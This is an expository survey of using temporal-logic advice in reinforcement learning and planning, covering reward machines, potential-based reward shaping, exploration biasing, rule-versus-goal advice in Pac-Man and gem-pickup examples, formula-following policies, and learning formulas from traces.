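A network can give an approximate answer in 3 milliseconds if it has learned from the right examples. Random positions are a poor choice because few of them resemble the positions that decide a game. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore added positions from the network's own play. After training it on an initial set, they had it choose the moves in 4,000 games and compared its estimates with the exact probabilities. They added each position where the estimate was wrong by more than 0.2 to the training set, with the correct answer, then retrained the network and repeated the process.

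After five rounds, a player that took the move the network rated safest survived 58% of games, and one that used the exact probabilities survived 70%. A player using a network trained on the same number of random positions survived only 18%.

They then put the network into the tree search and ran 100 games for each version in the 9-by-21 maze with four random ghosts.

| Player | Wins | Time per decision |
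|---|---|---|
| MCTS without selection advice | 55% | 9 seconds |
| MCTS with exact advice at the root | 90% | 17 seconds |
| MCTS with the network at the root | 71% | about 9 seconds |
| MCTS with the network at every node | 87% | about 9 seconds |
| a second network that imitates the whole search | 64% | almost none |

The version in the first row appears to keep the simulation advice, which would explain why it did so much better than the plain MCTS of 2020 with a smaller budget of 40 iterations and 20 simulations per node. The 55% therefore does not measure search without any advice.

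The network is less accurate than Storm, but it is fast enough to use throughout the tree, which makes up for nearly all the lost accuracy. In the last row, the second network replaces the search as well. Chakraborty and colleagues trained it in the same way, on the decisions of the search that won 87% of its games. It wins over a quarter fewer games than that search, but it can play in real time.

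They also measured how much the teacher's quality matters, using a game where a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. The game is small enough for Storm to compute the best policy, which reached the target 93% of the time. A network that imitated this policy reached it 81% of the time, more often than MCTS itself, which managed 77%. A network that imitated MCTS reached it 69% of the time.

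Creating the examples and training the safety network took 9,000 hours of processor time. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that using the network saves that much time after about 4 million decisions, or roughly 40,000 games. A network trained on positions from one maze would probably need retraining for another, whereas the formula "never touch a ghost" works in any maze without change. The network also lacks the guarantee that made the exact version attractive, because a network that is almost always right can still rate a fatal move as the safest.

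## Advice turned into reward

A learning agent changes its behaviour to collect more reward, so a designer can also steer it by attaching reward to a formula. If the reward comes only when the agent satisfies the whole formula, it learns nothing from an episode in which it gets the key but never finds the door. The automaton allows earlier rewards because its state changes as soon as the agent gets the key.

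### Adding the automaton's state to the agent's state

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for visiting room A and then room B. Its position doesn't record whether it has been to A, so the same move into B can earn 10 points or nothing, and the problem is no longer an MDP.

According to *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026), the usual solution is to pair each environment state with the automaton's current state. "In the doorway of B, A not yet visited" and "in the doorway of B, A visited" are then different states, and the agent can learn a different value for each. The result is called a product MDP, and ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms work on it without changes.

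The growth in the number of states is a larger problem. Kantaros and Wang used automata with 7 to 64 states, which turned a grid of 2,500 squares into product MDPs with 17,500 to 160,000 states.

The pairing is simplest when the automaton is always in exactly one state. For "key, then door", such an automaton can use the three state sets as its states, called "no key", "key" and "done" here.

### Reward machines

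A reward machine is an automaton with a reward on each edge. Toro Icarte, Klassen and two colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A designer can draw a reward machine by hand or generate it from a formula. Olivieri and colleagues point out that the automaton for an LTLf formula is already a simple reward machine, with a reward of either 0 or 1.

A reward machine specifies the task when its rewards are the ones the agent is supposed to maximize. If the only reward is 1 point on the edge into "done", the best policy is one that satisfies the formula, and a mistake in the machine makes the task itself wrong. When the environment has its own rewards, such as the 1000 points for the red door, a designer may add the machine's rewards only to speed up learning. The best policy should then be the same with or without the machine.

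The agent can also learn faster from a reward machine without any extra reward. Suppose it walks into room B before visiting A. It earns nothing, but it can work out from the machine that the same step would have finished the task if it had already been to A. It stores this imagined experience and learns from it too. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the technique counterfactual experiences for reward machines. Its weakness is that some imagined situations can never occur, such as standing on a forbidden square with no violation recorded. Bagatella and colleagues note this problem in a similar method for LTL.

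### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding artificial rewards to speed up learning. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state a number Φ, its potential, which is higher the more promising the state seems. Each step then brings an extra reward of

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(current)

on top of the environment's own reward. Bagatella and colleagues credit the method to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). When the advice is a formula, the potential can depend on the automaton's state alone.

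Let γ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 0 for "no key", 50 for "key" and 100 for "done".

| Step | Calculation | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| any step before the key | 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 0 |
| reaching the key | 0.9 × 50 − 0 | 45 |
| each idle step after it | 0.9 × 50 − 50 | −5 |
| reaching the door | 0.9 × 100 − 50 | 40 |
| each idle step after that | 0.9 × 100 − 100 | −10 |

The agent now gets a signal when it reaches the key, long before it has found the door. It also has an incentive not to delay once it has the key.

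These rewards don't change which policy is best, because they cancel out over time. If x₀, x₁, …, x_T are the states of the product MDP that the agent passes through, the discounted total of the extra rewards is

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(xₜ₊₁) − Φ(xₜ)] = γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀)

Every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. For example, Φ(x₁) has weight +γ when the agent arrives at x₁ and −γ when it moves on. This leaves only the starting state's potential, which is the same for every policy, and a term for the end.

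If the episode never ends, the end term shrinks to zero because γᵀ does. Shaping then changes every policy's total by the same amount, −Φ(x₀), so the policies keep their ranking. Shaping likewise lowers the value of every action in a later state by Φ of that state. An agent that starts with all its shaped estimates at 0 therefore behaves as if it had started with Φ as its guess at the true values. Bad advice amounts to a bad first guess. It can waste a lot of time, but enough experience will correct it.

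### When the episode ends

If the episode ends, the designer has to give every terminal state a potential of 0 so that the end term disappears. The 40 points for reaching the door are therefore correct only if the episode continues afterwards. In the grid world, the episode ends at the door, so the last extra reward should be 0.9 × 0 − 50 = −50.

The agent loses a discounted total of 50 on reaching the door, whether the episode ends there or continues. If it continues, the agent receives 40 at the door and then −10 on every later step. Those later penalties have a discounted total of −100 from the next step onwards, so the total at the door is 40 − 0.9 × 100 = −50. The environment's 1000 points far outweigh this loss.

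Take an episode in which the agent reaches the key on its first step and the door on its fourth. With a potential of 0 at the end, the extra rewards add up to

45 − 0.9 × 5 − 0.81 × 5 − 0.729 × 50 = 0

which is exactly what an agent that never touches the key receives. With a potential of 100 at the end, the total is 65.61 instead.

That surplus can change the best policy. Suppose a blue door, four steps away in the other direction, needs no key and earns 1050 points. Discounted over four steps, the blue door is worth 36.45 points more than the red one, so the agent should ignore the advice. The surplus of 65.61 for following the advice makes the red door worth more instead. With the terminal potential at 0, the agent can still learn that the blue door is better.

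### Why a plain bonus is riskier

Suppose the designer skips the potentials and gives the agent 45 points whenever it is at the key. If the agent can step off the key's square and back on, it collects 45 points every second step, for a discounted total of about 237. Reaching a red door 30 moves away earns 1000 points, but at the same discount rate that is worth only about 47. Ignoring the small penalty for each move, the best policy is to step on and off the key's square forever.

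Potentials prevent this even if the designer attaches them to squares instead of automaton states. With a potential of 50 on the key's square and 0 elsewhere, the agent gains 45 by stepping onto the square and loses 50 by stepping off. The loss comes one step later, so its discounted value is also 45, and the agent gains nothing from the loop.

A bonus on the edge from "no key" to "key" also stops the hopping, because the automaton never goes back to "no key". But it can still make the agent fetch a key it would do better without, just as the bonus of 10 for avoiding nails outweighed the 7 points the nails route was worth.

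Kantaros (2022), in *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, objects that rewards for intermediate goals can lead to policies that are suboptimal for the original task, and that how much such rewards help depends on how someone splits up the task. Potential-based shaping solves the first problem but not the second, since someone still has to choose the values of the potential function.

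### Computing the potentials from the automaton

Bagatella and colleagues compute the potentials instead of asking a designer for them. Their formula is the task itself and may describe behaviour that never ends, so their automaton accepts a trace only if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Rewards are discounted only with each visit to an accepting state, not with each step, so a slow success counts as much as a quick one.

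To estimate how promising each automaton state is, the program treats the automaton as if it moved randomly on its own. At first it assumes that every edge out of a state is equally likely at each step, including the one back to itself. This greatly overestimates how quickly an agent progresses when it may need 30 moves to reach a key, but it gives every state a useful value before the agent has ever succeeded.

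For example, suppose the task is to get the key and then reach the door without touching nails on the way. Besides "no key", "key" and "done", the automaton needs a "failed" state.

- From "done", the agent collects 1 point per step, discounted by 0.99 each time, so the value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.
- From "failed", the value is 0.
- From "key", the automaton stays put, moves to "done" or moves to "failed", each with probability 1/3. The value v satisfies v = v/3 + 100/3 + 0, so it is 50.
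- From "no key", the same calculation gives 25.

Used as potentials, these values give the agent 25 points for reaching the key and 49 for reaching the door. The agent loses 25 points for touching a nail if it doesn't have the key and 50 if it does. Idle steps carry no penalty, because there is no discounting outside "done".

As the agent trains, the program combines its initial assumption with counts of the automaton's observed transitions. In the tabular experiments, the assumption counted as much as 1,000 observed steps. If the agent has left "no key" 10 times by reaching the key and 100 times by hitting nails, the potential of "no key" drops from 25 to about 22. The program needs the assumption because, with counts alone, every value and every extra reward would be 0 until the agent first succeeded.

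Some formulas, such as plain "key, then door", are impossible to violate irrecoverably. For these, an automaton that moves at random is certain to reach "done" eventually, so every state has a value of 100 and the agent gets no signal for reaching the key. Bagatella and colleagues therefore add an imaginary failure state that the automaton can enter from anywhere. The agent never enters it, so the estimated probability of entering it falls during training. When they left this state out, the method did no better than using no exploration rewards.

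Bagatella and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same using the cancelling argument above, which again requires an end term to vanish. This term vanishes if the agent keeps returning to an accepting state, because each visit multiplies it by 0.99. That condition can fail in a random environment where even the best policy sometimes ends in failure. If an agent never succeeds, the end term remains and rewards it for reaching the most promising automaton state it can, which they consider a benefit early in training.

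### Testing the computed potentials

The tabular tests used Q-learning in grid worlds, with three kinds of task at three levels of difficulty. In one, the agent had to follow a corridor one square wide for 7, 9 or 11 squares without leaving it. In another, it had to visit a row of 7-by-7 zones in order within 70 steps. In the third, it had to circle a forbidden zone repeatedly.

Bagatella and colleagues compared their method with three others: Q-learning by itself, Q-learning with imagined experiences, and shaping with potentials that favour rarely visited automaton states. They report learning curves averaged over 10 runs, not final scores. Their method learned faster than the others, and its lead grew as the tasks got harder. The ranking stayed much the same when the environment repeated the agent's previous action 10% of the time instead of carrying out the chosen one.

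Imagined experiences worked as well as shaping when the zones were close to the start. They help an agent that already reaches the right zones by chance but in the wrong order, while shaping helps more when the zones are far apart.

The proof doesn't strictly cover the tabular experiments, because it assumes a scheme with no penalty for delay. Under that scheme, Q-learning gave most actions the same value, so the experiments used ordinary discounting instead.

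In the remaining tests, which used simulated robots, an arm had to line up three cubes, a four-legged robot had to walk down a narrow corridor, and a two-legged one had to do front flips indefinitely. The results were much noisier, but shaping matched the stronger alternatives on the easier tasks and probably beat them on the harder ones.

Shaping of this kind gives extra reward only when the automaton changes state, so an agent that never reaches the key gets no help in finding it. Bagatella and colleagues expect their method to fall short where such changes are very rare. Toro Icarte and colleagues' distance function provides this help in their version of R-MAX, but only because the designer tells the agent where the key is. A designer who knows the location could include the distance in the potential, since the cancelling argument allows Φ to depend on the agent's position as well.

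### Biasing actions instead of rewards

Kantaros and Wang leave the reward unchanged and use the automaton only to bias some of the agent's exploratory actions. All exploration fades to zero over time, so the agent ends up following values learned from the unmodified reward.

A robot in a corridor, three squares from an exit on either side, illustrates how the biased action is chosen. Its moves to the right succeed with probabilities 0.51, 0.9 and 1, which multiply to 0.459. Its moves to the left succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.324, so the biased action is to go right. However, the program compares only the shortest paths. If one exit is two unreliable moves away, with a 49% overall chance of success, and the other is four certain moves away, the biased action still leads towards the nearer exit. The biased action is therefore useful for exploration, but the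 robot should not follow it indefinitely.

The program also measures progress by counting automaton edges, and Kantaros and Wang admit that the route with the fewest edges may be the hardest to carry out. They prove that a suitable amount of bias makes the agent more likely to reach the next automaton state in the fewest possible steps. But that amount depends on the true transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

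In the two experiments on visiting places described earlier, a moderate bias worked on the largest grid and the strongest bias failed. Two further tasks complicate this pattern. In one, agents had to patrol four places forever. After 100,000 episodes on the largest grid, agents with a moderate bias satisfied the formula with probability 0.51 or 0.45. Agents that explored in standard ways stayed below 0.2, and those with the strongest bias again did badly.

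The other task was to complete either of two sets of visits, one of which could not be guaranteed. The strongest bias did best, reaching a probability of 0.8 after about 20 minutes of training. The best standard method, which favours actions in proportion to how good they seem, reached 0.6 in that time and 0.76 after 38 minutes. So the right amount of bias varies with the task, and Kantaros and Wang offer no reliable way to find it in advance.

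The agent doesn't need very accurate estimates of the transition probabilities. Performance hardly changed when updates to these estimates stopped after the first 30 episodes on the small grid, or the first 100 on the middle-sized one. The biased action depends only on which move is most likely to reach the next square, and the agent learns that long before it knows the exact probabilities.

### Shaped reward machines on simulated robots

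In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) report a comparison that is much less favourable to shaping. They trained three simulated robots (a point that moves on a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant") on five tasks. The arenas had no physical obstacles, only regions that the formula required the robots to avoid. The methods they tested included a reward machine with both imagined experiences and shaped rewards.

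Their own method gives the agent the coordinates of its next goal and learns a separate estimate of whether an action will ever lead to a violation. It also uses hindsight experience replay. When the agent misses its goal, the program stores the attempt a second time as though the place the agent reached had been the goal, so the agent learns how to reach places even when it fails.

The third method, the logical options framework, trains one policy for each goal and subtracts 1000 points for every step in a forbidden region. The table gives each robot's success rate as a percentage of test episodes, in the order point, quadcopter, ant.

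| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical options | Shaped reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| two goals in order | 83.8, 100, 98.8 | 98.8, 98.8, 91.2 | 0, 0, 1.2 |
| two goals in any order | 98.8, 92.5, 98.8 | 100, 92.5, 76.2 | 61.3, 0, 2.5 |
| one goal, avoiding a region | 100, 95, 85 | 0, 15, 8.8 | 3.8, 2.5, 3.8 |
| two goals, avoiding a region until the first | 60, 97.5, 87.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0 |
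| two goals in a loop, avoiding a region | 62.5, 82.5, 77.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Each figure is an average over five training runs of 5 million steps, with 16 test episodes per run. The logical options framework had 5 million training steps for each goal.

The shaped reward machine failed even at reaching two goals in order, a task with the same structure as "key, then door". This is consistent with the gap in shaping described above, because an agent in a large continuous space may hardly ever reach the first goal by chance. The large penalties also failed to keep robots out of forbidden regions.

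When Manganaris and colleagues ran their method without hindsight experience replay, its success rate on the first four tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. The shaped reward machine averaged about 6% on the same tasks, so shaping did not make up for the missing replay. But the two agents differ in other ways, and there was no reward machine without shaping to compare with, so the experiment does not show how much shaping contributed.

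Olivieri and colleagues argue that hindsight replay is hard to combine with ordinary formulas. It treats the place the agent reached as if it had been the goal, so the goal has to be expressed as a location. A proposition such as at(key) is only true or false, and the coordinates behind it are hidden in the labelling function. They therefore write the condition as arithmetic inside the formula, for example (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r², which means "within distance r of the point (x₀, y₀)". The program can then replace x₀ and y₀ with the position the agent reached. In their continuous-control experiments, adding hindsight replay to imagined experiences worked better than imagined experiences alone when the goals were complex.

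In all these experiments the formula defines the task, so following it is always right. The RockSample test by Skaisgiris and colleagues kept advice separate from reward but did not use potentials. None of these experiments measured how long a learner takes to recover from potentials based on bad advice, although the theory guarantees that such potentials don't change which policy is best.

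## Low-level rules and high-level goals

A person can use temporal logic to write a high-level goal, such as "Get the key and then go to the door", which lists places to reach without specifying the moves. They can also write a low-level rule, such as "Go up whenever the square above is free", which specifies when to make a move but gives no destination. The two kinds of advice require different knowledge from the adviser and different abilities from the agent.

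### From single moves to whole games

Skaisgiris illustrates the range with three pieces of advice for Pac-Man, who can eat ghosts for a short time after swallowing a power pellet. The formulas below are one way to write this advice, which Skaisgiris states in words.

| Advice | Formula |
|---|---|
| only move where there is no wall | G((wall-left → ¬left) ∧ (wall-right → ¬right) ∧ …) |
| after eating a power pellet, keep moving towards a ghost until the power ends | G(eat-power → X(towards-ghost U ¬powered)) |
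| eventually eat all the pellets | F all-eaten |

The advice about walls is an actionable rule, which names actions to take or avoid and usually the conditions for doing so. The advice to eat all the pellets is a high-level goal, which describes a result and lets Pac-Man decide how to reach it.

The advice about power pellets lies between a low-level rule and a high-level goal. It describes a manoeuvre with a start and an end, but Pac-Man still has to choose a ghost and find a way to it. Such formulas are easy to get slightly wrong. If a power pellet is the last pellet on the map, the game ends as soon as Pac-Man eats it. X is then false because there is no next step, so a win violates the formula.

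Whether advice is low-level also depends on what the agent can already do. In an open field, Pac-Man can follow the advice "move towards the ghost" by choosing one of four moves. In a maze, he first needs to find a path. If the designer gives him a routine for reaching the nearest ghost, the chase becomes a single action.

The distinction between low and high levels is separate from the one between safety ("never") and liveness ("eventually"). Skaisgiris points out that "always avoid ghosts" is high-level advice, although Pac-Man can never finish doing it. All four combinations exist:

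| | Safety | Liveness |
|---|---|---|
| names actions | never move into a wall | at some point, move right and then pick up a gem |
| names no actions | always avoid ghosts | eventually eat all the pellets |

### Counting plans in gem pickup

The gem example comes from gem pickup, a small game that Skaisgiris devised. An agent stands on a line with gems on it. At each step it moves left, moves right or tries to pick up a gem, and it has to collect all the gems in as few steps as possible.

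Suppose one gem is one cell to the agent's right and another is two cells to its left. The agent has six steps, and the line is long enough for any six moves. With three actions available at each step, there are 3⁶ = 729 plans, and only one collects both gems: right, pick up, left, left, left, pick up. Collecting the left gem first would take seven steps.

| Advice | Formula | Plans that comply | Is the solution among them? |
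|---|---|---|---|
| move right, then right again | right ∧ X right | 81 | no |
| at some point, move right and then pick up | F(right ∧ X pickup) | 352 | yes |
| pick up only an uncollected gem you are standing on | G(pickup → on-gem) | 119 | yes |
| eventually collect all the gems | F ∀(g ∈ gems).collected(g) | 1 | yes |

"Right, then right again" fixes two actions and leaves four free, so 3⁴ = 81 plans comply. It excludes the solution because it makes the agent walk past the nearer gem. Of the 119 plans that follow the pick-up rule, one collects both gems, 54 collect one and 64 never pick anything up. An agent can follow this rule by just moving back and forth until time runs out.

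Skaisgiris prints a version of the pick-up rule with "and" where it needs "implies". Taken literally, that version requires a pickup at every step. For the last formula, the trace has to include the instant after the sixth action, because the second gem doesn't count as collected until then.

### Search saved and competence required

The high-level goal is the best advice by the count of plans because it leaves only the solution, but it doesn't specify which action comes first. Progression also never rejects a partial plan for an "eventually" goal. A planner that examined every partial plan of one to six steps would examine 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 partial plans.

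The pick-up rule applies at every step, so the planner can drop a plan at the first bad pickup. That leaves 216 partial plans. Adding the reverse rule, "whenever you are standing on an uncollected gem, pick it up", reduces the partial plans to 68 and the complete plans to 32, which still include the solution.

A high-level goal saves more search when the planner is more capable. A planner that can work out how many steps it needs to collect the remaining gems rejects "left" as a first action immediately, because it would then need six more steps and has only five. This is why Toro Icarte and colleagues gave their agent a background knowledge function.

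Estimating the distance to one fact at a time is not always enough. In gem pickup, the program's scoring rule sends the agent to the nearest gem, which produces the solution above. But if there is a third gem five cells to the right, going to the nearest gem each time takes 14 steps, while collecting the left gem first takes 12.

The goal in gem pickup is also limited as advice because it restates the task, which gives a planner that already has the reward no new information about what counts as success. It helps mainly if the program splits the goal into one part per gem and uses the parts to track progress.

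### What the adviser has to know

A person can recommend "right, then right again" only if they know where the gems are and have at least roughly solved the puzzle. To write the pick-up rule or the goal, they only need to understand how picking up works or what winning means, respectively.

The same difference determines which advice still works when the layout changes. The pick-up rule and the goal suit every arrangement of gems, but "right, then right again" suits only some, because a fixed sequence of actions has no conditions. Low-level advice can therefore transfer well as long as its conditions capture the reason for the action.

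*Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (Veronese, Meli and Farinelli, 2025) tests this kind of transfer in a version of Pac-Man where the player sees ghosts and food only within two cells and must estimate where the rest are. It uses rules that a program learned from games on a 10-by-10 map with two ghosts. The rules' advice is to move in a direction if the chance of food there is above 40% and the chance of a ghost is below 80%.

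The rules guide DESPOT, a planner that searches a tree of possible futures using a lower and an upper estimate of how well the player can do. Veronese and colleagues calculated the lower estimate from the moves the rules recommend. They compared one-step rules with persistent rules, which say when to start moving in a direction and when to continue. The table gives the average discounted reward with the better of their two upper estimates.

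| Source of the lower estimate | Training map | 17-by-19 map, four ghosts | Same large map, more aggressive ghosts and less food |
|---|---|---|---|
| always go north | 35.6 | 21.8 | −1.4 |
| one-step rules | 55.6 | 67.1 | 10.6 |
| persistent rules | 59.0 | 71.5 | 12.9 |
| hand-written rule | 52.4 | 72.6 | 16.3 |

Rules from the small map clearly helped on the larger one, even when the ghosts behaved differently. The advantage of persistent rules over one-step rules is less certain. With a cruder upper estimate, the one-step rules scored 11.1 in the last setting and the persistent rules scored 9.8. The one-step rules also used some concepts that the persistent rules lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

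These results are more favourable to low-level rules than the RockSample test by Skaisgiris and colleagues, where both one-step and repeated-action rules made a learning agent perform worse than it did without advice. One possible reason is that a planner can simulate a bad recommendation before acting on it, while a learner without a model has to try it.

### Damage from error

In gem pickup, each wrong move adds at most two steps, one there and one back, if the agent is free to ignore further bad advice. After going right twice, for example, it can turn back and collect both gems in eight steps instead of six. In a world with holes, a single wrong move can end the episode.

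A mistaken goal can waste many more steps, because the agent may travel a long way before it learns anything. Following "go to the left end of the line first" wastes two steps on a short line and thousands on a long one. The agent recovers only if it has that many steps to spare, as it did with "go to every nail" on the nail map.

An error in an "always" rule repeats wherever the rule applies. For example, an agent that obeys "never move left" can't collect any gem to its left, in any layout, however much time it has. An agent that treats the rule as advice will eventually try moving left, but a program may keep discouraging the move in every new state where the rule applies.

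### Rules with conditions, and conflicts between them

Earlier work on advice for planners, by Meli and colleagues, used rules with no reference to time, such as "if the target gem is to the right, go right". Skaisgiris shows how to rewrite any rule of this form in temporal logic by placing "always" in front of it:

G(conditions → action)

For the example, this gives G(target-right → right). The direction of the arrow matters because G(on-gem → pickup) requires a pickup whenever the agent is on a gem, while G(pickup → on-gem) only forbids pickups elsewhere.

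The translation makes a rule stricter than its author may have intended. In the original system, a rule marks an action as advantageous, so two rules can recommend different actions. In the translation, the rule requires the action. Suppose the advice is

G(gem-right → right) ∧ G(gem-left → left)

where the conditions refer to any uncollected gem. At the start of the example there is one on each side. The agent would have to move right and left in the same step, so none of the 729 plans comply, even though each rule seems sensible.

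The rules that Veronese and colleagues used for RockSample can conflict in the same way. One recommends starting east if a rock to the east, no further north than the rover, has more than a 70% chance of being valuable. Another recommends starting west if a rock on the neighbouring square to the west has less than a 90% chance of being valuable. Both rules apply when the rover has a promising rock to the east in its own row and a doubtful one immediately to its west.

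One remedy is to rank the rules. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) derives condition-action rules from demonstrations and gives each a priority that depends on how close to the goal the demonstrator was. In gem pickup, giving "right" priority over "left" produces the six-step solution. The same priority produces a seven-step solution in the mirror image of the layout, where the nearer gem is on the left.

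Another remedy is to choose a target first, so that only one direction applies. The older RockSample rules that Veronese and colleagues reproduce do this, using each rock's distance and its chance of being valuable. Choosing the nearest gem works in both mirror images, but not in the three-gem example, where the right choice depends on the whole tour.

Veronese and colleagues keep all the recommendations and treat them as weights. In Monte Carlo tree search, they give each recommended action a head start in selection and make it more likely in the random simulations, depending on how well its rules fitted the training examples. Every other action keeps some probability, so with enough simulations the planner can still find the best one. With DESPOT, they instead follow the recommendation that lasts for the most steps. This settles the conflict quickly, but lasting longest doesn't show that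 a recommendation is the best.

### Policies that follow formulas

In a grid, a hand-written distance function lets an agent use the advice "get the key". For robots and richer worlds, researchers have trained neural networks to follow LTL formulas. The network receives the current state and a description of what the formula still requires, and is trained on many random tasks. It can then attempt a formula it has never seen, without retraining. LTL2Action was an early example.

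Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, describe a recent one called StructLTL. It handles a new formula as follows:

1. The program builds an automaton for the formula and lists the paths through it that satisfy the formula.
2. For each edge on a path, it writes a condition to reach and a condition to avoid, such as "reach the yellow zone" and "stay out of the blue one".
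3. A learned value function estimates which path the agent is most likely to complete from its current position.
4. The policy network receives that path's conditions and chooses actions until the automaton changes state. The program then selects a path again.

During training, the agent earns 1 point for completing a sequence of conditions and loses 1 for meeting a condition it should avoid. The sequences are at most two steps long.

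Jackermeier and colleagues tested the StructLTL agent in two simulated worlds, one with coloured zones and one with crates and vases in a warehouse. On 18 finite tasks that it had not trained on, its success rates ranged from 80% to 99%, compared with 6% to 98% for LTL2Action. One task was to take a crate to region B without putting it down on the way. StructLTL completed it 95% of the time and LTL2Action 41%. In another test, the agent trained on conditions that joined at most two facts with "and", then succeeded in 77% to 97% of attempts at tasks whose conditions joined three.

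A program could also give the policy one subgoal at a time. This makes learning easier, but the policy doesn't know what comes next. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that has to get a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench. There are two rooms, which the agent can enter only by one-way conveyor belt. Both have a parcel, but only one has the right tool. An agent told only to get a parcel has to guess the room, so it can't succeed more than 50% of the time. An agent that receives information about the whole formula learns to choose correctly.

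Working on one subgoal at a time can do very well when early choices don't rule out later ones. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) reports an average success rate of 95% on one group of four tasks with coloured zones, compared with 9% for DeepLTL, an earlier system that plans over whole sequences. But Jackermeier and colleagues tested the one-subgoal method in a world where entering a purple zone makes all the green ones disappear. On the three tasks that required looking ahead, it succeeded 49% to 65% of the time, while StructLTL succeeded 92% to 94% of the time.

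Long formulas are also difficult because their automata can be huge. Abate and colleagues build only the automaton states that the agent reaches, and describe each state to the network by what remains to be done and which facts would help or hurt. In one family of tasks on a 7-by-7 grid, the full automata had 1,072 states on average. Their program built about seven states per episode, and the agent succeeded 91% of the time. LTL2Action succeeded 12% of the time, and DeepLTL had not chosen a first action after ten minutes.

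They also tested advice of the power-pellet type, in which the agent must respond to a trigger. Each task had eight rules such as "until you reach the goal, whenever you see the trigger, eventually go to one of these two places". The agent completed essentially all of these tasks on the grid and 98% of them in the world with coloured zones. Trained policies can therefore carry out manoeuvres in addition to reaching simple goals.

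With these systems, a person can write a high-level goal such as "take the crate to region B" without supplying a route or a distance function, because the agent learns during training how to reach such goals. The designer still has to supply a training environment, and usually a labelling function. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) removes the need for a labelling function by learning the link between raw observations and propositions together with the policy, using only formulas and recorded experience. *PlatoLTL* (2026) handles large vocabularies by treating propositions as instances of a few predicates with adjustable parameters, so that "within 2 metres" and "within 3 metres" can share a predicate instead of being unrelated symbols.

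Because the formula defines the task here too, a policy that is good at following formulas will also follow a bad one. To use such a policy for advice, a designer could let it suggest actions during exploration while a separate learner judges the results by the environment's own reward. This would make good advice easier to act on without forcing the agent to follow bad advice.

### Combining the levels

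Gem pickup shows why a planner may benefit from both low-level rules and a high-level goal. The pick-up rules shorten the search but leave 32 plans, and only the goal identifies the right one. With the goal alone, a simple planner can't reject wrong plans early. With both, it examines 68 partial plans instead of 1,092 and can recognise the solution.

However, one bad rule can undermine the combined advice. If a person adds "right, then right again" as a requirement, no six-step plan satisfies all the advice. Adding rules also makes conflicts more likely. If the low-level part is a preference instead, the planner can drop it when it conflicts with the goal, which avoids the worst outcome.

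The rules in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* reduce such clashes by recommending an action only when both the current state and the goal match their conditions. The rules also use variables instead of the names of particular objects, so a rule learned from two objects can apply to twenty. The actions are high-level, and another part of the system handles the detailed movements.

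The experimental evidence for combining low-level rules with high-level goals is weaker than it first appears. On the four-room maps, adding "avoid nails and holes" to advice about keys and doors turned failure into success. But neither piece of advice names an action, so the experiment combined high-level safety advice with high-level liveness advice. Veronese and colleagues did combine low-level rules with a planner that pursues a larger objective, but that objective came from the reward, not from a second formula.

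A direct test would give the same planner a low-level rule, a high-level goal, and both together, in the same environment. Neither Toro Icarte and colleagues nor Veronese and colleagues ran this test. It would be most informative where rewards are sparse. If the planner receives frequent rewards for progress, those rewards already provide much of the guidance that the high-level goal would, and low-level rules may be the more useful addition.

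## Where advice comes from

People wrote most of the formulas discussed so far, and writing them takes skill and time. Bacchus and Kabanza needed several pages of definitions to guide a planner on a table with only three spaces. Meli, Mazzi and colleagues (2022), in *From POMDP executions to policy specifications*, warn that even domain experts can find it hard to write effective specifications. Skaisgiris adds that the work often involves extensive trial and error. Programs can do part of this work by learning formulas from recorded behaviour or by translating ordinary sentences into them.

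### Learning a formula from good and bad traces

The learner receives a set of good traces and a set of bad ones. It looks for a formula that is true of every good trace and false of every bad one. This is passive learning, which means the learner can't ask for more data.

If no trace is in both sets, a solution always exists, because a formula can simply list the good traces. Suppose there are two of them in gem pickup, "right, pick up" and "left, left, pick up". Leaving out facts about the surroundings, the list is

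(right ∧ X pickup ∧ ¬X X true) ∨ (left ∧ X left ∧ X X pickup ∧ ¬X X X true)

where ¬X X true means that the trace has no third instant. The formula fits both traces and no others. If the next gem is two cells to the right, the agent needs to go "right, right, pick up", and the formula is false of that trace.

A penalty on length discourages formulas that merely list the good traces, because such a list grows with every good trace while a general rule stays the same size. Skaisgiris therefore looks for the shortest formulas that fit.

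Some very short formulas are useless too. The tautology right → right is true of every trace, so it fits any set of good traces but gives the agent no guidance. A single bad trace rules it out, because the formula must be false of bad traces. If there are no recorded bad traces, Skaisgiris suggests adding an artificial one.

Recorded data can also contain mistakes, and then a formula that fits every trace may be very complicated or may not exist. A learner that tolerates errors gives each trace a penalty and minimizes the length of the formula plus the penalties for the traces the formula misclassifies.

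Learning formulas from traces is hard even without mistakes. Skaisgiris cites proofs that it is NP-complete for several fragments of temporal logic, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Formulas as logic programs

Skaisgiris uses an existing program, ILASP, which learns rules in a language called answer set programming. In this language, a programmer writes facts and if-then rules, and a solver works out which sets of facts fit them. For example, the rule

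`right :- target(G), distance(G, D), D >= 1.`

means "go right if G is the target gem and its distance D is at least 1". ILASP solves the reverse problem. It receives examples of what the rules should produce, and finds the rules. *FORM* (2025), a paper on learning reward machines, describes an ILASP task as having three parts: background knowledge, a set of rules that the answer may use, and examples.

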